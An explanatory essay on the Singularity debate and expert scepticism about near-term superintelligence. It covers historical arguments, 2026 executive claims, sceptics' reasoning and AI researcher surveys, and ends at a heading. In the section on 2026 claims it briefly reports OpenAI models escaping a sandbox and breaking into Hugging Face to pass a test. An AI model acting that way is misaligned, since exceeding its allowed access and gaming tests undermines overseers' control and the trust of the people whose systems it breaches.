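# Expert scepticism about near-term superintelligence: when to trust a consensus and when to judge for oneself

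## What do people mean by the Singularity, and why does it matter who believes in it?

The Singularity is a predicted period in which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world faster than humans can foresee. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers have argued about the idea since the mid-twentieth century. Their debate had little effect on anyone else until 2026, when heads of AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun and other experts replied that it had not, and perhaps never would.

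Someone with no training in the field could have met the whole disagreement in a single weekend that November. On Friday the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. On Sunday Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has invested heavily in AI, wrote on the social network X that superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed everyone to the Singularity. His post named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered him within hours. LeCun's reply, which NDTV printed in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), was that no car yet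 drives itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. (One user retorted that the seventeen-year-old had also had seventeen years of training.)

Forecasts from other informed people differ just as widely. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, says nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. All of these people know more about AI than the outsider does, and they cannot all be right, though some of the conflict comes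 from using one word for several things.

### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

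Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the Singularity in the 1980s and predicted its date in the 1990s. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected this trend to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, leading to a runaway process. He chose the word "singularity" because he thought humans would have to discard their models of the world past that point.

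Two details of Vinge's essay get less attention than the date. He thought that superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, close links between humans and computers, or improvements to human biology, as well as from AI. He also described what would happen if the Singularity failed to arrive. If nobody could automate the design work that increasingly complex chips require, hardware would level off early in the twenty-first century, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

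The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045. By the time academic philosophers took an interest, there were already at least three versions of the Singularity: Good's explosion of machine intelligence, Vinge's point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Kurzweil's long acceleration of technology in general.

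David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, took Good's explosion as the core meaning in *The Singularity* (2010). He separated it from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without getting more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the new computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, speed would be infinite after four years. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but he sees little reason to think human brains are close to the physical limits.

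He then set out the argument for superintelligence in steps. Call a machine at least as intelligent as an average human "AI", one more intelligent than any human "AI+", and one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse "AI++":

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

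Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers used "defeaters" to mean anything, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The time limits are very loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. A reader could accept every step of his argument and still think that Musk, Turner and the AI Futures Project are wrong about the 2020s.

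### Three claims inside one word

What divides people in 2026 is mostly the timing, and here the most useful piece of sorting comes from the philosopher Dan Williams. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the believers' outlook into three claims:

- **Automated AI research.** Within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and progress will speed up dramatically. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement.
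- **Superintelligence.** The loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- **Rapid transformation.** The world will change radically very soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, where electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

None of these ideas entails the next, but people treat them as one because each seems to lead to the next. Consider the step from automated research to superintelligence. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each generation they build is 10% more capable than the one before. After fifty generations, capability has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine still designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but the total improvement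 never exceeds about 21%. Good's argument doesn't specify how large the gains are or how long each one takes, so it doesn't show which of these would happen.

In *The Singularity* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher placed opinions on a scale that runs from no human-level AI, through human-level AI and AI+, to the full explosion. A person can stop at any point on the scale. Danaher put his own probability for AI+ at about 0.75 and declined to give one for the explosion.

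One can also get off between superintelligence and rapid transformation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes near to doing so. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and also that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different: people would still love their families and swim in lakes. (He expected them to be wildly different in other ways, so he is at most halfway off the train.)

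Williams stresses that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone who expects AI to take over most AI research by 2045 agrees with the believers about direction but disagrees about speed. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments apply only to speed and scale.

Someone who doubts the Singularity as a whole may still think parts of it are likely. Suppose a person gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated within a few years, a 50% chance of superintelligence if that happens, and a 50% chance of rapid transformation if superintelligence follows. The probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. A newspaper could fairly describe this person as a sceptic about the Singularity, or as someone who expects machines to take over AI research within a few years.

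### "We are in the Singularity"

The summer of 2026 showed what happens when people don't distinguish between the meanings of "the Singularity". In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and reached the open internet. It said they had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them pass the test. Days later a podcast released an interview in which Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity". Musk wrote much the same on X.

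Reporters then defined the word in three different ways. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), described it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science, in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, described it as the point beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. These are different events, so a person could reasonably think that one had happened and the others had not.

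Altman means something milder than any of these. In his 2025 essay, the Singularity happens "bit by bit", wonders become routine, and using AI tools in AI research already counts as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". By that standard, his July statement was probably true, and had been for a year or more. It was also nearly impossible to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, on this view each new capability can count as another sign that the change has come.

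The critics used stricter standards. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a Singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, whereas the OpenAI models were pursuing a task that humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the escape on incompetent sandboxing. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and then considered the possible definitions himself. He argued that AI has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the machines off, and that humans have plainly not merged with AI through brain implants. He also argued that AI does not meet Good's definition, a machine that surpasses every human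 at everything. Marcus had earlier listed ten feats that such a machine should manage, including Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and by his count AI could then do two at most. He made that count four months before the Riemann proof, and both the list and the scoring were his own. Still, he was surely right in July that AI did not meet Good's definition. On 31 August, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk himself predicted that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which implies that it could not yet do so.

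People also disagree about whether we would notice the Singularity when it arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks The Week collected in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing.

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary enough to change the answer to whether it exists yet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. R&D World explained in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of a hundred thousand such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. He also dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up". Greg Brockman, the president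 of OpenAI, thought the field was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims replace the original idea, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, with high scores on known tests or economic usefulness.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the word and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, a lower bar than Chalmers's mouse comparison sets but still a very high one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a superb performance at one cognitive task, so it does not by itself establish what Musk said it did. LeCun's examples, driving and household dexterity, are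 partly physical, so a machine might fail at both and still be superintelligent by this definition. His objection would count more directly against a claim that HLMI had arrived.

### Odds and track records

Once the words are fixed, a real disagreement remains about what will happen and when. Two tools help with it.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

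posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 9 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves to odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

The ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the Singularity had begun with how likely it would be if it had not, and people tend to forget the second half. Altman's July statement is what one would expect to hear if the Singularity had begun. But he leads a company that gains when people believe it has, and he had already written in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", so he might well have said the same thing if it had not. The ratio is probably not much above 1. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at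 the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, wherever one stands on it. People would therefore feel they were living at a turning point whether or not they were, so the feeling should not change anyone's estimate.

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. Good was a Bayesian statistician, and according to Gizmodo he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data. A sceptic who considers superintelligence strictly impossible can't learn from new data about it, and neither can a believer who considers it certain.

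Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says "70%" about a hundred different events, about seventy of them happen. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts, and superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so nobody has a track record on that question. People do have records on smaller questions, such as when a machine would pass a given test, but people disagree about how far those records carry over.

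It should not matter much to a specialist who believes in the Singularity, because a specialist can examine the reasons. Most people can do so only in part. They can see the gap in Good's argument, but they don't work in a laboratory where they could check whether the gains are shrinking. For them, the opinion of a LeCun or a Turner is evidence. Its likelihood ratio depends on how much more likely that person would be to express the opinion if it were true than if it were false, which is affected by their track record, money, reputation and social circle. What should people who can only partly check the technical arguments believe when specialists disagree?

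## What reasons do expert sceptics give?

Someone who can't fully check the technical arguments can still learn what reasons the sceptics give and which ones the past two years have weakened. Williams uses the term "responsible AI scepticism" to separate the better reasons from the worse. His responsible sceptic accepts that AI has improved very quickly, and does not call today's systems fancy auto-complete, deny that they can do things they have already done, claim that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Such a sceptic can still have doubts about speed and scale, for instance that superintelligence may turn out more uneven and less powerful than believers expect.

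Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for this position. Responsible sceptics therefore have to accept that the believers might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Do current methods lack something?

LeCun and Marcus both think the systems behind the present boom are missing an essential ingredient, though they disagree about what it is.

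Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. LeCun objects that this teaches them about words rather than about the world. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* (2026), reported two flaws that he thinks no patch can fix: language models cannot predict the consequences of actions, and they cannot plan by searching through possible sequences of actions. For instance, when asked whether to walk to a car wash a hundred metres away, many models recommended walking because it is close, overlooking that the car has to go too. LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, which would learn to predict in outline what happens next. When someone pushes over an open bottle of water, anyone can predict that the table will get wet, even without knowing exactly which way the bottle will fall or how the light will play on it. A system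 that could make such predictions could try out its plans before acting on them.

LeCun's recent statements vary in strength. In June he told the VivaTech conference that better language models could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He also has a commercial interest in being right about this, as Altman has in the opposite view. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March to build world models.

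Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and ordinary program code. He argued for such hybrids in a March 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title has proved a poor forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the best AI completes half the time. Williams notes that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In an October 2025 keynote described by R&D World, Marcus was still arguing that the benefits of building ever larger models had begun to fade, but if they had, other improvements more than made up for it.

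In an interview that Infobae discussed in *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026), Gary Marcus said that since late 2023 AI companies have surrounded their models with conventional code, as he had urged, while telling the public that they were only making the models bigger. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, offers some support for this claim. Its code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

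But the number of lines of code shows little about where the intelligence is. In the expert systems of the 1980s, hand-written rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In Claude Code, the model supplies the knowledge, and the surrounding program handles permissions, tools and memory. Being right would also be awkward for Marcus, because if hybrids were the missing ingredient, the companies have been adding it for three years, and that is a reason to expect faster progress.

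Some of LeCun's claims still hold. He told Musk in November that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training, and nobody produced one. His claim about driving was weaker. NDTV reported one user's reply that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun had asked for cars that drive in all conditions, so he was strictly right, but machines can now do most of that task. Another user compared him to the people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The car-wash question is the same sort of evidence. It shows that particular models make a mistake, but a later model built by the same method may not make it.

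To his credit, LeCun has also put a date on his forecast. He predicts that the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though the solution may take longer. In late November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at LeCun's former employer, Meta, did not yet see that need. He wrote after the Riemann proof that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026).

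The best reply to LeCun accepts most of his argument. He agrees that language models are becoming really good at writing code, as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and his proposed design leaves code, mathematics and paperwork to them. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. So systems that don't understand physical things like bottles and car washes might still automate AI research (the first of the believers' three claims) and then find the new paradigm that LeCun says is needed. His argument counts against an early superintelligence only if finding that paradigm takes abilities that language models also lack.

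### Does self-improvement run into limits?

The philosopher David Thorstad starts from a more generous position. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI might come near human intelligence. He doubts that improvement would then go on fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A singularity requires the general intelligence of AI systems to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (several factors of ten) above the human level.
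2. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on.
3. A single part of the process that cannot go faster is enough to hold back the rest.
4. Finite resources and the laws of physics eventually slow every route to better machines.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
6. So growth will probably slow too early for a singularity, unless someone gives strong reasons to expect otherwise.
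7. The leading philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, don't give such reasons.

He concludes that nobody should place much confidence in the hypothesis. (He also appeals to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.)

The first premise requires intelligence to grow very fast. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Real quantities sometimes follow such a curve for a while, as world population did for much of the twentieth century. In 1960 three scientists published a model in which population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

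On the second premise, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The fish in the shallows go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips are his closest parallel to AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014 only by putting in eighteen times as much research. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same trouble because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

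Thorstad also disputes the defences offered by Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average human, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without designing a computer. Bostrom divided the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, and suggested, partly from Moore's law, that the difficulty would fall as the systems improved. But that reading of Moore's law assumes that research effort stayed about constant, when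 it actually rose eighteenfold.

This is a good answer to Chalmers and Bostrom, but the second premise is a weaker case against an intelligence explosion than it looks. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes *k* times as much research as the one before and multiplies the amount of research AI systems can do in a year by *m*. Each doubling then takes *k*/*m* times as long as the last, so progress speeds up when *m* is larger than *k* and slows down when it is smaller. "Ideas get harder to find" means only that *k* is greater than 1, which leaves open whether *m* is larger than *k*.

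In Thorstad's own example, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or about 15% from one doubling to the next. If AI were like chips, and each doubling raised the research output of AI systems by more than 15%, the loop would keep accelerating until it met some other limit.

So the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But strength in chess and Go is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains Elo points steadily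 is improving exponentially if one counts odds instead.

Thorstad challenged believers to produce a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially, and in 2024 he had seen none. METR's task lengths now look like one, though they cover only certain software tasks, and the curve, which has risen since 2019, may flatten as population growth did.

A believer can also drop the first premise. Thorstad allows that ideas getting harder to find may not much hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Superintelligence requires only outperforming the best humans, which may be no more than a jump from where AI stands at the end of 2026. Millions of copies of a machine as clever as a good researcher might also change the world quickly, even if no machine were a thousand times cleverer than a human. Thorstad's arguments count more against Chalmers's AI++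 and curves that run to infinity than against the automation of AI research or machines moderately better than humans.

### Work that no program can mark

The third premise, about bottlenecks, has held up better. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a job without limit but the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Which parts of AI research might machines be unable to speed up?

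In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) suggest one possible reason for scepticism, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When a program can mark the answers, an AI system can attempt a task millions of times and learn from the marks, but nobody has a program that marks whether a research question was worth asking.

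All three took part in the most direct test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

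The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of revisions. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

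Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that a machine had written them, and both companies have since released stronger models. AI-written papers have also passed blind review, at a workshop in one case and a leading conference in another. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to those acceptances because reviewing is erratic and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Still, they tested habits such as knowing when to start again, and nobody can say how many more generations it will take before models have them, though one or two might be enough.

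In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the method behind the Riemann proof won't transfer to medicine, business or robotics. The method depended on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into it. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. He also stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months.

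Some of his details were wrong. He took the proof's length of 250,000 pages as a sign that it was inelegant, but Alpöge had made up that figure as a joke. The proof is about 60,000 pages long, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, though even that length is hardly elegant. The help also went both ways. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge described steering the work to the right starting point, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Programmers also use Claude every day, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

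Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about checking. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Sceptics and believers agree here that AI quickly learns tasks with definite tests, but they disagree about how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

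A good deal of AI research is easy to score, and agents have already beaten human baselines on one such task, speeding up the training of a small language model. Perhaps an AI system could make up for poor judgement by running ten thousand experiments and keeping whatever raised the score. But suppose that AI can't speed up choosing questions, designing experiments and recognising dead ends. Nobody has measured what fraction of research time these take, but if it is a third, automating everything else would make research at most three times faster. That would be a huge change for the industry, but nothing like an intelligence explosion.

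Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a separate argument against rapid transformation outside the laboratory. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they expected these effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to adopt them proceed at different speeds.

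Self-driving cars support this argument better than they support LeCun's. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers and note that people resist them anyway. Economic statistics are weaker evidence. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus observed that AI had barely affected the global economy by September 2026. But someone who expects an explosion in 2028 would also expect ordinary figures in 2026, so these figures barely help us decide who is right.

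Believers reply that a superintelligence would find ways around the bottlenecks. This is hard to assess without knowing what it could do, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that it makes every question about institutions irrelevant by assumption. They don't regard the bottlenecks as permanent, though. They ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up drug testing, and if such reforms succeed, AI will change the world sooner. Their argument also has little force inside an AI company, which can use a new model to help design the next one without waiting for a clinical trial. The first two of the believers' claims could therefore come true on time even if hospitals and tax offices changed little.

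### Is there one scale to climb?

Some sceptics think there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites eleven works that dispute whether "intelligence" and "generality" are sound concepts. Narayanan and Kapoor called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, a machine can be far above us in one and below us in another, with no moment at which it overtakes us. These sceptics are disputing the second of the believers' claims, and the evidence of 2026 fits their view rather well. Even Turner told the NDTV conference that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with tasks that humans find fairly simple.

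The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that even "AI" names no coherent set of technologies and is only a marketing label applied to chess programs, translation software, protein prediction and text generators. This is persuasive as history, because John McCarthy and his colleagues first used the term in a 1955 grant proposal for a mixed collection of projects. It is less persuasive about the present, because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also writes software, and jobs that different once required separate programs. Bender may be right about the word, but her argument doesn't help predict what a system of this kind will be able to do in 2028.

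A good reply to the more moderate version of the argument is also available, which is that superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, the first is better however the points are awarded. Similarly, a machine that outperformed the best humans at every cognitive task would be superintelligent even if "intelligence" had no unit. The weight given to each task matters only while humans are better at some tasks and machines at others, as is the case now. A person who cares most about mathematics and a person who cares most about housework can therefore rank the same machine differently.

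Claims with numbers in them are more vulnerable. Wang wrote of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans in every field, and it is hard to say what he meant. A thousand times faster or a thousand times more copies would make sense. Thorstad, arguing the other side, has the same problem because his fifth premise compares the growth of intelligence with the growth of computing power, which also requires a unit of intelligence.

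Thorstad calls the doubts about general intelligence "well taken" but doesn't rely on them, partly because Chalmers had found a way to avoid them. The argument for an intelligence explosion works just as well if one replaces "intelligence" with the ability to design AI systems. A machine could be bad at housework, and at most of what an eight-year-old does, and still design AI systems well enough to start the loop of self-improvement.

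## What do surveys show that experts expect?

LeCun, Marcus and Thorstad are only three people, and reporters tend to quote them because they disagree with the heads of AI companies. Surveys give a better idea of how common their doubts are among researchers who never appear in the news. The typical respondent expects machines to outdo humans at most work this century, but much later than the company heads do. These dates are less reliable than they look in headlines, because changing the wording of a question can move the answer by more than fifty years.

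### Authors at the leading conferences

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, her team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

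The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task human workers do. Respondents estimate when it will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it, assuming no major disruption to science. A separate question is about machines that can do every occupation. The table shows the year by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
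|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2059 comes from the team's first write-up, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later made it 2060.)

Surveyed researchers thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The survey team had also started inviting researchers who published in six venues instead of two, but those from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the new invitations don't explain the change.

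Respondents also dated several dozen specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between 2022 and 2023, these dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved about thirteen years earlier. Of the 18 milestones that the survey had also covered in 2016, respondents now gave later dates for 15. Researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI far more than their estimates of when it would do particular things. That impression may still be right, because ChatGPT was good evidence that one system could do many different things, but hardly anyone can have arrived at 2047 for HLMI by adding up forecasts for individual tasks.

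HLMI is also different from superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave an even chance that a feedback loop in AI research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher does not quite expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously. In a poll of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents already expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level machines.

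The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the 10% makes no sense, because a machine that beats humans at everything would already be vastly better. That doesn't strictly follow, since a machine could be only slightly better at each task, but HLMI probably won't arrive that way. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so by the time it overtakes humans at the last one, perhaps plumbing, it will probably have been far ahead at most of the rest for years. Superintelligence requires only nearly all cognitive tasks, so it could arrive before HLMI. The survey therefore doesn't establish 2042 as the experts' earliest date for superintelligence.

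### Every task or every job?

The dates in the two right-hand columns of the table should be much closer together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in the latest survey, the forecast date for machines doing every job was 56 years later than the date for every task. Differences between the respondents can't explain the gap, because the team assigns people to the two questions at random.

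Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing major disrupts science. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. The second difference looks more important, because people who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than people who have only read the words "every task".

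It is hard to say which answer is better. The longer question makes people think about difficult cases, but it might also lead them to exaggerate the difficulty. Newspapers nearly always report the earlier date. Adamczewski found in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that people had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. The survey team admitted in a 2022 post to "biasedly" leaving the occupations out.

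Another change of wording doubles the number of years until the median respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance. The team asks half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and asks the other half for the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023, the median answer in the first group was a 50% chance within 20 years. In the second group, it was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The published date combines the answers of both groups.

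### From three answers to one date

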